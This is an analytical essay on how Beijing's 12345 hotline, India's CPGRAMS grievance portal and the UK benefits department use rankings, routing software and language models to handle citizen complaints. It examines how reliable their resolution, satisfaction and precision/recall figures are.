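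Li and colleagues describe a complaint from June 2019, when a resident used the hotline's app to report an unauthorised multi-storey building going up in a narrow alley. The software picked out the keywords "unauthorized construction", "zoning" and "hazard" and within minutes sent the case to the street office, the district's Urban Management Bureau and its Planning Bureau, with the street office as lead. If one of the three was slow, the scores of all three fell. In 2021 the researchers watched a street office director show district leaders the live dashboard and tell a bureau chief that his missing inspection report was lowering the street's figures. Another official said this would have been unthinkable before the reform.

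Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues write that units still negotiated with the district's command centre to pass requests to somebody else. Their source, a department head at the hotline centre, said in September 2021 that the city kept refining its categories to stop this. The department head was responsible for the list of categories and would have had little reason to invent the problem.

The two accounts may partly describe different steps. The hotline sends a request to a district or directly to an office, and the district can then decide which of its departments gets it. That leaves the district a lot to allocate. In Chaoyang, the district with the most requests, district departments handled 87.5 per cent of them in 2025, and streets and towns handled the rest. Li and colleagues' own interviews also contain something like negotiation, in which two officials could not get rid of a request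 but had to persuade somebody else to do the work. One had to deal with a pipe that belonged to the water bureau because the request had come to the street first. The other phoned a slow bureau "ten times a day".

I would trust the claim that officials cannot dispute an assignment less than the claim that disputing it has become riskier.

Li and colleagues compare the case in the alley with what they suppose would have happened before the reform. Neither study counts how often requests are reassigned, though some must be if the software ever sends one to the wrong place.

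Both teams had access that an outsider would not get and depended on the cooperation of the officials they studied. They still report problems that the city would be unlikely to publicise, such as exhausted staff and hasty repairs. A larger gap is that neither list of interviewees includes residents. Li and colleagues quote one resident, who praises the hotline, but the evidence on residents' behaviour in both studies comes mostly from officials.

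### Who gains and who loses

Residents who know how the system works get better results. A street official told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues in 2022 that people were learning to phrase their complaints so that the software marked them as urgent. Soon Kueh's *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability* describes videos in which Chinese internet users trade advice. One recommends setting a deadline for solving the problem and also delivering a paper copy of the complaint to the local office.

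Wording may affect the outcome of a request even when nobody intends it to. *Big-Data-Assisted Urban Governance* (2025), a study by researchers in Nanjing, found that offices completed more requests when a model could easily predict the category from the written record. A clear record may help an office act, but simple problems are also easier to describe and to fix, so the correlation does not show that better wording would have helped. The operator writes the record, so a caller who explains things badly may depend on the operator's patience.

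Repeat callers gain attention in Beijing because each repeated demand counts as a new case, whereas New York groups several heating complaints from one building under a single primary complaint. An official whose town handled about 600 cases a month said that the same people kept raising the same demands and that there was often no way to settle them. Solving one person's problem also brought more complaints from others. Operators are not allowed to hang up, even on people who seem to be calling because they are lonely.

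People who complain about a policy are among the losers. Officials class some requests as "unreasonable", including challenges to school admissions and to the demolition of illegal buildings, as well as cases that the complainant refuses to regard as solved. Over the past decade the city has demolished a great deal of housing, most of it occupied by migrants. A street office can't reverse a demolition or create a school place, however low its score falls. A neighbour who reports an illegal building may therefore have three agencies respond within minutes, while its residents get a report explaining why their request is unreasonable. In 2025 the hotline received 265,000 requests about unauthorised building and 276,000 about demolition and relocation, though the second figure also includes requests from people affected by ordinary redevelopment.

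In one district, requests connected with a national campaign for "civilized" cities made up 7 per cent of the total in the first half of 2022 but 15 per cent of the unsatisfactory outcomes. Some disputes may never enter the system. A draft notice from Henan Provincial Government, *关于进一步规范和提升12345政务服务便民热线服务的通知* (2025), would have that province's hotlines refuse matters that belong to the courts, arbitration or administrative review, or that are already in the petition system, and tell callers where to go instead. The notice applies a national guideline announced in the State Council's *China to further standardize, enhance 12345 hotline services* (2025). Sending a legal dispute to a court is sensible, but it also keeps some of the hardest cases out of the hotline's figures.

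Frontline officials used to be able to dismiss a grievance they thought unreasonable, but now they must investigate it and write a report. Li and colleagues see the freedom to dismiss complaints as a buffer, because it let officials set trivial ones aside when they had too much to do. One official had not taken a weekend off in months. The overloaded offices Lipsky described coped by rationing, and the Beijing reform makes rationing visible without adding staff. Street office directors did gain the power to summon officials from bureaus that used to ignore them.

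### What 97 per cent measures

The city says that offices solved 97.3 per cent of problems in 2025 and that 97.7 per cent of callers were satisfied. The figures for 2024 were 96.7 and 97 per cent, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). They were 53 and 65 per cent when the reform began, according to another document on the government's website. Li and colleagues report that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from more than 20 days to fewer than five.

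These figures probably reflect a real improvement, since a pothole that takes two months to fix is hard to hide from the person who reported it. But the resolution rate depends on what callers say on the phone, and the offices have good reason to speak to them beforehand. In 2025 the hotline answered 63.6 per cent of requests itself and sent 9.4 million to an office. Asking whether the government solved the problem makes most sense for those 9.4 million. From 2025 the city also stopped counting as dispatched the requests that went to companies through a special channel, which makes the 15.3 per cent fall in dispatched requests hard to interpret.

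Rates this high make it hard to tell a good office from a mediocre one. In a town with 600 cases a month, one percentage point is six callers, or fewer if the centre phones only some of them. A county in Inner Mongolia reports that it solved 98.31 per cent of problems, yet China City News' *大数据精准“画像” 多部门协同“破题* (2026) lists imprecise dispatch and buck-passing among the difficulties the county set out to fix.

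An interviewee told Li and colleagues that some offices "just do a quick fix", get the resident to report being satisfied and close the request within seven days without fixing the cause. The researchers do not estimate how common this is. The seven-day deadline encourages it, because an office that clears a drain five times can score better than one that spends a month replacing the pipe.

The worst failure came with the lockdowns of 2022. Sixth Tone's *When China’s Fix-Everything Hotline Breaks Down* reports that angry callers overwhelmed Shanghai's 12345 that spring, as residents sought explanations of the rules and help in desperate situations. The author had studied hotlines in two other cities, where operators could only pass problems on. In one, the operators worked for a telecommunications company. One operator described the job as taking flak for the government.

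In the autumn, complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care flooded Beijing's hotline. The ranking can push a street office to use the powers it already has, but street offices could not lift a lockdown, and one of Li and colleagues' interviewees said the three rates became meaningless. The pandemic weights described in 2021 may have made matters worse, because for the requests that street offices were least able to solve, they gave the most weight to quick replies and the least to satisfaction.

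### Language models in the hotlines

Beijing's hotline had 1,710 operators in 2024, according to China Daily. Software drafts requests for them to edit and suggests answers during the call (Beijing Municipal Government, 2024). That year the centre also tested a robot that phones people to ask the three evaluation questions. If the robot replaced human callers, it would collect the figures that officials' careers partly depend on, and people may answer a robot differently than they would a person.

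Other places moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong language model in early 2025. In Liaoning province, the model identifies the lead department when a problem involves several. *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma, 2025) reports the hotline's technical head as saying that people had got this right about 85 per cent of the time and the model more than 95 per cent. Dispatch time fell from ten minutes to a few seconds, according to Soon Kueh.

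If both figures are right, misdirected requests fell from 15 in 100 to fewer than five, which would be a large gain for the complaints that offices used to pass around. But Ma does not report how many cases the hotline checked or who decided which department was correct. Beskorovainyi tested the Russian-language models on 1,500 appeals that were not in their training data, and even the best fell well short of 95 per cent with only three types to choose from. The Liaoning model was also trained on earlier dispatches. If the test treated those dispatches as correct, a high score could partly come from repeating the decisions of staff who were wrong 15 per cent of the time.

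Hangzhou's DeepSeek assistant received 62,314 questions in 2025, replied to 59,370 and had an accuracy of 95.2 per cent, according to Zheng (2026), a reporter for China City News. But 59,370 is about 95.3 per cent of 62,314, so the "accuracy" figure may be the share of questions that got any reply, not the share of replies that were right.

The Hangzhou assistant also decides when a request needs a person. In November 2025 a resident reported that a public bicycle station had stopped letting people rent or return bikes. The software judged that it could not settle the problem itself and sent the report to the bicycle company, whose staff traced the fault to a broken power line. The station was working again the next day. If the software wrongly handled a request itself, the mistake would be harder to notice than an unnecessary referral, because a resident who gets a fluent answer about the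 rules for bicycle stations may give up.

Most Chinese hotlines had not gone this far when researchers at Sun Yat-sen University surveyed 36 major cities. Soon Kueh reports that 14 offered an AI service on their hotline websites, of which five could file a request and three could transfer the user to a person. The researchers found the models weak at solving problems. In June 2026, Zhang Xiaojin of Tsinghua University still saw wide differences between cities, and he told Zheng that many were only answering calls and passing them on. Shanghai is buying more AI, and the municipal government's 2026 tender, *采购需求*, specifies a model that writes up requests, works out what callers want and recommends how to handle them.

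In Shenzhen's Futian district, each of 70 "digital employees" has a human guardian who is responsible for its mistakes. Ma quotes a local official saying that AI cannot make independent decisions and may be biased by its training data. A guardian can correct a document before it goes out, but it is less clear how a guardian would notice that a model had been sending a certain kind of complaint to the wrong department for months.

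### Software or ranking?

Most of Beijing's improvement came before language models, so they cannot explain it. According to Li and colleagues, the resolution rate had already reached 97 per cent by the end of 2022, almost the same as in 2025.

Software may have done less of the early dispatching than Li and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests. That paper describes automatic dispatch in June 2019, but Zhang and colleagues, who studied 2019 and 2020, write that more than 1,400 employees sorted the complaints and sent them to offices. Wenzhao Li is an author of both papers. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues say that either staff or software might assign a request, and a person chose the category in Mr Wang's case.

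Zhang and colleagues offer the best evidence on the ranking itself. All 333 streets and towns used the same hotline, so the software cannot explain differences between them. Those with a low rank tended to improve the next month, and those with a high rank tended to slip. Officials seem to fear the bottom of the list more than they value the top. Some of this would happen without the ranking, because an office that had bad luck with its callers one month will usually do better the next. But luck alone would not obviously explain why the effect was weaker in districts with more streets and towns, where each leader has more subordinates to watch and a single office is less exposed.

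Other accounts reach similar conclusions. Wang (2022), in *指派责任制*, attributes the responsiveness of many Chinese cities to the assigned work order, with its named office, deadline, supervision and evaluation, which could be issued without a computer. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, also credits the rankings with making local officials attend to complaints. Li and colleagues give software a larger role. They argue that political pressure came first, but that leaders could not have checked millions of cases without a system that recorded who had each request and when it was overdue. That seems right, though a shared database that tracked deadlines would do most of this without any model that reads text.

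Li and colleagues expect that the same technology would produce superficial compliance in cities where leaders do not punish poor results. Nobody has tested this properly, but comparing Beijing with other parts of China may be a way to do so. In 2024, according to Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues, Beijing was the only Chinese city that collected hotline data centrally, ranked its streets and towns on them and let the results affect officials' careers. Liaoning uses the dispatch model without that arrangement. Its hotline has announced that requests now reach the right department faster and more often, but has not said whether the departments solve more of them.

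## India's national grievance portal

People in India can complain about almost any public body through one website, the Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS), run by the Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances (DARPG). Central ministries alone received 220,909 complaints through it in July 2026, the highest monthly total that year up to then (DARPG, 2026). As in Beijing, the government ranks the offices that answer complaints and phones complainants afterwards. But in India the officer who handles a complaint also classifies its outcome, and several of the classifications remove the complainant from the list of people to phone.

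### Who can file, and about what

A complainant registers once and then files on the website or in an app. Anyone who can't do that can post a letter or visit one of more than 500,000 Common Service Centres, where local agents help people use government websites. The portal accepts complaints in English and 22 Indian languages. It doesn't handle right-to-information requests, cases before a court, religious matters or the employment grievances of government staff, according to *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026), a factsheet from the government's Press Information Bureau.

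DARPG's *Comprehensive guidelines for handling the Public Grievances* (2024) lists more exclusions, including suggestions and anything that affects the country's territorial integrity or its relations with friendly states. Requests for benefits under government schemes do not count as grievances either. Officers pass them to the relevant division and then close them in bulk.

That last rule gives officers a lot of discretion. Asking to join a housing scheme is a request, and reporting that an approved instalment never arrived is a complaint, but many messages fall in between. One category, named after the state housing corporation HUDCO, received 20,878 complaints from 2022 to 2025. Many came from people asking what had happened to their application, whether they were eligible, or why they were not on the list of beneficiaries.

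### Automatic routing and the category list

Staff used to forward complaints by hand. Since 2022 the software has sent each one straight to a "Grievance Redressal Officer", the frontline official the ministry has matched to the complaint's category. There were 109,125 of these officers in June 2026, up from 10,232 in 2014. On the written form, complainants choose a category from the ministry's list. The choice of destination has therefore moved from forwarding staff to the people who write the list, and partly to complainants.

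The officer has 21 days (30 before August 2024) to deal with an ordinary complaint and three for an urgent one. If the complaint belongs elsewhere, the officer must pass it on within 48 hours and may not close it by replying that it does not concern the office. If it raises issues for several officers, the one who received it must collect their answers.

Each ministry is supposed to review its categories every six months. The labour ministry's "Recruitment" category shows why this is needed. It received 14,117 complaints from 2022 to 2025, but when DARPG read a sample, most were not about recruitment. People had filed there because a private employer was withholding their final salary, gratuity or the certificate they needed for their next job.

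DARPG began to overhaul the categories in 2024 and had introduced new lists for 36 ministries and departments by the end of July 2026. The changes make the statistics harder to interpret. Complaints about housing loans fell from 4,071 in 2024 to 821 in 2025, but DARPG warns that part of the drop came from moving complaints to other categories.

DARPG also gives ministries a better score if few complaints land in "Others". In July 2026, only 56 of the labour ministry's 32,520 complaints were there. The "Recruitment" complaints suggest that this is partly because people who find no suitable category pick a wrong one. The categories may fit better since the ministry's new list went live in June 2025, but the small number in "Others" can't confirm this, because wrong choices would also keep it low.

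### Which parts of the AI work now

In December 2021 DARPG signed an agreement with the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur to add AI to the portal. The resulting analysis system for officials launched in September 2023. It counts complaints by ministry, state and district, drafts letters and helps officials look for common causes, according to Press Information Bureau's *Dr Jitendra Singh launches the Intelligent Grievance Monitoring System (IGMS) 2.0* (2023). It analyses complaints already filed and does not route them.

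Since 30 May 2026, citizens have been able to describe a problem aloud to the chatbot Samadhan Didi in any of 22 languages. Bhashini, the government's language software, transcribes and translates the speech. The chatbot then picks the ministry, department, category and sub-category, asking further questions if necessary.

The 2024 guidelines describe an AI filter that puts suspected spam and abuse in a separate box. If the officer agrees with the filter, the complaint closes automatically. The system also marks some complaints as urgent, using prompts specific to each ministry. Outlook Money's *CPGRAMS Grievance Redressal* (2026) therefore seems to be wrong in reporting that the portal uses AI only for the chatbot.

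| Component | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis system from Kanpur | Groups complaints and drafts letters for officials | Running since 2023 |
| Spam filter | Sets complaints aside for an officer to confirm | In use by August 2024 |
| Urgency tags | Mark complaints for handling within three days | In use by August 2024 |
| Samadhan Didi | Turns speech into a categorised complaint | Running since 30 May 2026 |
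| AI routing built into the portal itself | Sorts complaints however they arrive | Announced |
| Automatic replies and pre-filled reports | Do part of the officer's writing | Announced |
| AI check on closures | Looks for complaints closed or transferred without a remedy | Announced |

The urgency tags apply to few complaints. In July 2026 they covered 101 of the labour ministry's 32,520 new complaints and 418 of the home ministry's 8,650. DARPG publishes how many tagged complaints each ministry resolved, but not how many urgent ones went untagged, so the share of urgent complaints that the system tags is unknown.

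The announced parts belong to a new version called NextGen CPGRAMS. The Press Information Bureau said in December 2024 that this version would launch on 1 July 2025, but DARPG was still developing it in August 2026. The check on closures could be its most useful part. However, the new version would also include a model that writes officers' replies, which will make an empty closure read more like a substantive one. If the check relies mainly on the text of the reply, it may miss the cases it is meant to find.

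### Faster closure came before the software

The government reports that the portal handled about 301,000 complaints in 2014 and around 2.7 million in 2024. It also reports that the average time central ministries took to close a complaint fell from 157 days in 2014 to 15 days in 2025.

Little of this drop can be due to AI. The average had already fallen to 32 days in 2021, before automatic routing and the Kanpur system, so 125 of the 142 days saved came before both. It was 18 days in 2023, the year the Kanpur system started. Pressure from above, ten times as many officers and a shared record of deadlines seem more likely causes, though the government has not published anything that separates their effects.

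Jitendra Singh, the minister responsible, gives slightly different totals, with a rise from about 200,000 complaints a year to nearly 2.5 million. He says people file more because the government responds. That is probably part of the reason, but there are also more ways to file, and some people add to the total by filing again because nothing happened the first time. DARPG found repeated complaints about unsafe roads in the same places, after officers had told earlier complainants that they had referred the matter to the right agency.

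The 15-day figure also excludes the states, which handle complaints on the same portal. The states received 85,900 complaints in May 2026 and had 213,190 waiting at the end of the month, a backlog 24 per cent larger than in December, according to Outlook Money. Central ministries received twice as many complaints that month but had 81,075 waiting.

### What the 76 per cent leaves out

After an officer closes a complaint, a call centre phones the complainant. The government's factsheet gives a satisfaction rate of 76 per cent for January to June 2026, but this excludes people whose problem was not resolved. The June report from DARPG (2026) lists 266,560 responses about central ministries. In 114,327 of these, or 43 per cent, the problem was not resolved, although an officer had closed the complaint. Of the other 152,233 people, 116,280 were satisfied, which is 76 per cent of that group and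 44 per cent of all respondents.

This also changes the trend. The share of all responses that were satisfied was about 52 per cent in June 2024 (India Education Diary, *26th CPGRAMS Monthly Report on Central Ministries’ Performance Released by DARPG*, 2024) and about 54 per cent in July 2024 (India Education Diary, *DARPG Releases 27th Monthly Report on CPGRAMS Performance for July 2024*, 2024). If the call centre asked comparable questions in both years, satisfaction has fallen by around ten points rather than risen by more than twenty.

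On 17 June 2026 Singh told reporters that the government had achieved high closure rates but that complainants often remained dissatisfied, according to India Gazette's *Govt develops AI-HI hybrid grievance redressal model to boost citizen satisfaction*. To address this, he presented a model he called "AI plus HI", for human intelligence. He described its purpose, but not which decisions the software would make and which people would make.

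Ministries that handle complaints faster do not have more satisfied complainants. The table shows June 2026 figures for six large ministries, with percentages calculated from DARPG's counts.

| Ministry or department | Average days to close | Respondents with an unresolved problem | Respondents satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer Affairs | 2 | 60% | 28% |
| Posts | 3 | 36% | 50% |
| Telecommunications | 7 | 44% | 41% |
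| Labour and Employment | 25 | 43% | 45% |
| Petroleum and Natural Gas | 32 | 21% | 69% |
| Income Tax | 34 | 28% | 60% |

These ministries receive different complaints, so we can't conclude that people like delay, and a tax refund that arrives after a month is still a refund. But the average time to close a complaint is a very poor guide to whether anyone got a remedy.

DARPG's ranking of ministries still favours closing complaints. Closing them with a full report within 21 days counts for about 20 per cent of the score, the largest single item. As in Beijing, such a target rewards quick fixes. Satisfaction counts for 15 per cent, and people who reported a partial or late resolution are counted as satisfied. A low rate of appeals counts for another 15 per cent. Telecommunications was among the top three large departments in both June and July, although people had appealed against 30 per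 cent of its closures that year.

### Closing a complaint without solving it

Before closing a complaint, an officer normally files an Action Taken Report. In a report covered by Lokmat Times, a parliamentary committee welcomed the idea of using this document to help tell a real resolution from a mere "disposal", the Indian term for closure.

DARPG has since read about 50 such reports for each of the most common categories, together with what the complainants said afterwards. The samples are small and DARPG runs the portal, but it had little reason to make the results look bad. Airlines recorded refunds as "processed", and officers closed the complaints without checking that passengers had received the money. People with frozen post-office accounts were told their complaints were resolved while the accounts stayed frozen. Sometimes the only action the labour ministry recorded was an email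 to the employer. Insurance and hospital complaints often ended with a report from the insurer or the hospital.

Officers also closed cases by telling applicants for housing grants to contact the state government or the local council themselves. In complaints about ration cards, the department often forwarded the case to the state and closed it. When a state runs a central ministry's scheme, the 2024 guidelines require the ministry to find the answer itself. Some of the closures in the samples may be older than that rule, since the categories cover 2022 to 2025.

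The call centre cannot catch some of these closures. Under the guidelines, complainants are not asked whether they are satisfied if an officer refuses the complaint with reasons or marks it as frivolous, a suggestion, a request for a benefit or lacking information. Officers therefore help decide who is asked about their work. Practice may be less strict, since another passage has operators phoning about every closed complaint, but the centre collected responses on only about a quarter of closures in the first half of 2026. Even with some of the people most likely to object left out, 43 per cent of the problems were unresolved.

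In India's portal, the category list determines who receives a complaint, and the officer who receives it keeps wide discretion over what counts as an answer. Automatic routing changed little about that part of the job, except that the ranking now gives officers a reason to do it quickly. In the Dutch student grants system, by contrast, officials no longer handled ordinary cases.

### One appeal, to the next officer up

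A dissatisfied complainant can appeal once, to a more senior officer in the same hierarchy, who must take an independent view of the case within 30 days. Nobody phones complainants after an appeal to ask whether they are satisfied.

From January to June 2026, people filed 191,546 appeals against central ministries, about one for every six of the 1.09 million complaints the ministries closed in that time. The outcomes are hard to establish because DARPG counts the appeals that ministries close, not those they uphold. Some people who appealed over housing loans received the same reply as before. In June the petroleum ministry closed 15 of its 4,658 pending and new appeals within the time limit. By the end of July, 34 ministries and departments were taking longer than 30 days on average.

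In July, appeals fell from 32,269 to 19,778, while closures rose. That month DARPG was switching to a new call centre and used only online feedback for its ranking. People can lodge an appeal during a feedback call, so the likeliest explanation is that many people appeal only because a caller asks them. One month is weak evidence, and the number of appeals varies anyway. It was 25,019 in August 2025, according to that month's report (DARPG, 2025), and 31,485 in September, according to the September report (DARPG, 2025). But if the explanation is right, an officer who marks a complaint as frivolous, which excludes the complainant from the survey, also removes their easiest way to appeal.

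Each appeal covers the closure of a single complaint. The closest thing to a review of many cases is a series of meetings in which a ministry's top official reviews complaints. DARPG counted 398 such meetings between February 2025 and July 2026. They resolved 1,878 cases and took up 63 policy problems, while central ministries received well over a hundred thousand complaints a month.

Consumers can also bring cases online through e-Daakhil, a separate system that is slow too. In July 2025 a parliamentary committee was concerned that only 23 per cent of the cases registered there had been resolved, according to The Week's *Par panel flags low consumer case resolution rate under e-daakhil platform* (2025).

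### Who files

DARPG's reports break down complaints by ministry and category, and new users by state, but not by income, caste, sex or schooling, so readers cannot tell from them whether poor complainants get remedies as often as others.

The Common Service Centres offer a rough clue, since they exist for people who find the website difficult. They filed 8 per cent of complaints to central ministries in January 2026, 3 per cent in June and 4 per cent in July. Those people may have learned to file for themselves or stopped filing, and the totals don't show which. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which built and tested a chatbot for Indian consumers, lists legal language, uncertainty about which body has jurisdiction and strict time limits as barriers to complaining, but it does not measure who is put off.

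Samadhan Didi could help with the first two. A worker owed wages by his employer no longer has to guess that his complaint might belong under "Recruitment" in the ministry's list. Complaints to central ministries rose by a quarter between May and July 2026, just after the launch, and new registrations reached their highest level of the year. The chatbot may have caused some of that rise, but DARPG's monthly figures do not count complaints filed by voice separately.

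### What a spoken complaint can lose

A woman might tell the chatbot in Santali, one of the 22 languages, that her post-office account is frozen with her pension in it. The software has to recognise her words, translate them and choose a category, and each step can go wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that speech recognition and translation each keep the essential words in 95 complaints out of 100, and that the category is right in 90 out of 100. All three steps then succeed for about 81 per cent of complaints (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90). If speech recognition and translation each manage only 85 out of 100 in Santali, the result is 65 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real ones would not be, and a good follow-up question could repair some of them. Neither the factsheet nor the ministry's reply to Parliament, as ANI reported it in *CPGRAMS Crosses 15.2 Lakh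 Grievances* (2026), gives an accuracy rate for any language.

If a complaint is filed under the wrong category, the officer who gets it should forward it within 48 hours. A wrong record is worse, because if "the money has not come" becomes "the money came late", the complaint still reaches the right office and the officer has no reason to doubt it. The chatbot can speak, so it could read the complaint back to her in Santali before filing. That would catch many such errors, but not any that the translation back into Santali hides.

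Her problem also belongs to two ministries. DARPG found that most complaints of this kind begin with a cyber-fraud report against the account, filed through a national portal that the home ministry runs. The bank then blocks the whole account, and the branch usually can't lift the block. The software has to choose one destination. "Posts" would match the subject and count as correct in an accuracy test, but it would send her to an office that can't help. The officer there must collect answers from others but has no power over the police. In Beijing, a street office in that position can at least lower the scores of the bureaus that ignore it.

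Routing by subject tends to send a complaint to the office that deals with that subject, such as a bank branch, which may be the one that caused the problem. This is often what the complainant needs. When a cash machine debited ₹4,000 from a man's account during a power cut but paid out nothing, the bank checked the transaction and returned the money within two days. But if the two sides disagree about what happened, the office will be judging its own conduct. A person forwarding complaints by hand could have noticed this and sent the case to a superior.

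Corruption complaints do get separate treatment, since officers must consult the ministry's vigilance officer, but only if the complaints are filed in the corruption category. In July 2026 the banking division recorded 1,868 corruption complaints among 12,564, the labour ministry eight among 32,520, and the income tax board none among 5,034. Somebody in India very likely complained about a corrupt tax official that month. Some of these complaints may have gone to other channels, but the categories surely differ between ministries too, and a chatbot can only choose from the categories it has.

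### Andhra Pradesh and the missing district

The state of Andhra Pradesh uses AI more to inform supervisors than to route complaints. By September 2026, people had filed 23,100 complaints through the chatbot in its Public Grievance Redressal System. According to the state official Bhaskar Katamneni in Prokerala's *AI-powered PGRS makes grievance redressal process citizen-friendly, says Andhra govt* (2026), the system's main purpose is to show where unresolved complaints are piling up, so that District Collectors can concentrate on those areas. Software will also collect feedback after complaints are closed.

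A Collector heads the administration of a district, so a complaint that falls between two local departments can reach somebody with authority over both. The central portal assigns complaints directly to officers by category and has nobody in that position. A map of unresolved complaints is limited because it shows only places where people complain. Katamneni gave no figures for remedies, and in November the chief minister was still telling officials to resolve complaints faster, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Utilise AI Technology To Achieve Better Outcomes In Public Services* (2026).

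Tamil Nadu plans to join Anna Sahayata, a central government AI platform on which people can complain about subsidised food by WhatsApp or phone. The platform is designed to send complaints to officials at sub-district and state level. Tamil Nadu wants its District Revenue Officers added before it signs, because it believes they could settle many complaints locally, according to Prokerala's *TN set to join Centre's AI-driven grievance platform* (2026). If the central government refuses, these officers will have no formal part in resolving the complaints.

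## Two message scanners at Britain's benefits department

India's grievance portal tags some complaints as urgent, but the government does not publish how many urgent ones go untagged. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most benefits, has published such an estimate for one of its systems. That system scans messages to case managers from people on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and flags any that suggest a risk of harm. DWP uses another scanner to find vulnerable people who write letters. Both scanners affect how soon staff read what a person has written, but neither sets anyone's payments.

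The order matters because staff are short of time. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming 'vulnerable' claimants* (2026) describes a Public and Commercial Services Union survey in which 76.6 per cent of 4,744 members at DWP said there were not enough staff. One wrote that vulnerable claimants "often get missed". Members chose whether to reply and the union wants more staff, so the percentage may not hold for the whole workforce. But in May 2025 a select committee of MPs had also called DWP "deficient" in its treatment of vulnerable people (Dunton, 2025, *DWP creates new safeguarding team following MPs concerns*). DWP's accounts for 2024–25 list 59 new internal process reviews, which look into serious cases.

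### From a journal message to a red flag

People on Universal Credit have an online "journal" where they and their case managers write to each other. Specialist staff used to flag worrying messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours. Software now checks all of the roughly 2 million messages that arrive each month, according to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a form British government bodies use to describe their algorithms. DWP built the software itself. It considered large language models, but the software does not currently use one.

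The software searches each message for words and phrases, using patterns that can match several forms of a word, so that "evict" also finds "evicted". Each pattern has a weight. Logistic regression adds the weights of the patterns it finds to a fixed starting value and converts the total, *s*, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For example, with invented weights, the starting value might be −6, while "evicted" adds 2.5 and "no food" adds 3. A message containing neither would get a probability of about 0.2 per cent. One containing both would have a total of −0.5 and a probability of 38 per cent, so the software would flag it if the threshold were 30 per cent.

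The software learned from past messages how much weight to give words such as "evicted", so nobody at DWP has to decide this. The data were 53,635 messages that staff had flagged as urgent and a random sample of 5,354,268 others, with 80 per cent used for training and the rest for testing. As with Amsterdam's model, the weights reproduce the staff's habits.

Flagged messages appear in red on the case manager's dashboard. Case managers check the dashboard "periodically", so a flagged message sent on a Friday night may still wait. Case managers can also remove flags or add their own. The system records which flags came from the model, and DWP can use the flags staff add to retrain the model.

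DWP's *Journal messaging* tells staff that worrying messages should be flagged automatically and that they must highlight any that the software misses. DWP's *Suicide or self harm* requires staff to follow the Six Point Plan if a message gives any sign that a claimant is considering suicide or self-harm. When staff cannot reach the person by phone, the guidance suggests a home visit or a call to the local authority. The same rule covers what claimants type into the "to-do" forms in their accounts. DWP describes the scanner as reading only journal messages, so a threat typed into one of these forms may reach staff without a flag.

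### A month of messages, with assumed numbers

DWP reports that in 2024, 15.3 per cent of the scanner's flags were right (its precision) and it flagged 79.7 per cent of urgent messages (its recall). DWP does not report how many messages are urgent. If 1 per cent are, that is 20,000 of the 2 million. The training data contained about that proportion, but only because of how many non-urgent messages DWP chose to sample, so the true share could be quite different.

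If 20,000 messages a month were urgent, the scanner would find 79.7 per cent of them, or 15,940, and miss 4,060. Since only 15.3 per cent of its flags are urgent messages, it would raise about 104,000 flags a month, of which some 88,000 would be false alarms. If 10,000 messages were urgent and the percentages stayed the same, all of these numbers would halve. DWP must already know how many flags the scanner raises each month. If it published that number, anyone could use the two percentages to estimate how many urgent messages the scanner finds and misses.

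In this example, more than five flags in six are wrong, but a flagged message still has about a 15 per cent chance of being urgent, compared with 1 per cent for a message picked at random and about 0.2 per cent for an unflagged one. A case manager with ten free minutes should spend them on the flagged messages.

Accuracy is a poor guide here too, since software that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate. Yet DWP says it tracks accuracy and precision on a dashboard and may retrain the software based on them. It does not mention recall. Designers can usually raise both accuracy and precision by flagging only the most obvious messages, so the dashboard could show an improvement while the scanner missed more people.

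The threshold determines how many people the scanner misses. The middle row of the table below uses DWP's percentages, and the other two use invented ones to illustrate a stricter and a looser setting. The assumed time for dealing with a flag straight away is five minutes, enough to open the claim, look at its history and decide whether to phone.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Flags a month | Urgent messages missed | Staff hours on flags |
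| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter (invented) | 30% | 60% | 40,000 | 8,000 | 3,300 |
| As in 2024 | 15.3% | 79.7% | 104,000 | 4,060 | 8,700 |
| Looser (invented) | 6% | 90% | 300,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 |

The 2024 setting finds 3,940 more urgent messages than the stricter one, and each takes about 80 minutes of staff time. The looser setting finds another 2,060, at about eight hours each. Eight hours may well be worth spending to reach somebody who is in danger, but that time has to come from other claimants, including some of the 2,000 the scanner still misses.

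Case managers eventually read every message, so the five minutes are not all extra work. Most of the added burden comes from interrupting other work and from false alarms that would have needed only a short reply later. The numbers only illustrate the kind of choice DWP made, because it has published neither the threshold nor its reasons for choosing it. Outsiders would learn little from the threshold alone, but a list of precision and recall at several thresholds would show the alternatives DWP had.

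### Urgent messages that nobody labelled

The true recall is probably lower than 79.7 per cent. Before the scanner, specialist staff flagged only messages that contained certain key words. DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without those words may therefore count as non-urgent in its data. An urgent message such as "I have given my cat to a neighbour and paid what I owe" might contain none of them.

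If there were 5,000 urgent messages without a key word in addition to the 20,000 DWP can count, and the scanner flagged 1,000 of them because of other words, it would have found 16,940 of 25,000 urgent messages, a recall of 68 per cent. Its precision would be slightly higher than reported, about 16 per cent, because DWP would have counted those 1,000 correct flags as false alarms.

DWP does not explain what it compared the scanner with in 2024. If it used the old manual flags, the key words limit the result. If it used corrections by case managers, the result depends on managers noticing and marking the urgent messages the scanner missed, which they may not do if they are busy and have already phoned the claimant. Only a check of unflagged messages would show how many urgent ones the scanner missed.

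Whoever drew up the old list of key words also exercised discretion, before the flagging staff did, by deciding which messages those staff would consider. The scanner learned from the results, so that choice still affects which messages turn red, even though the manual process has ended.

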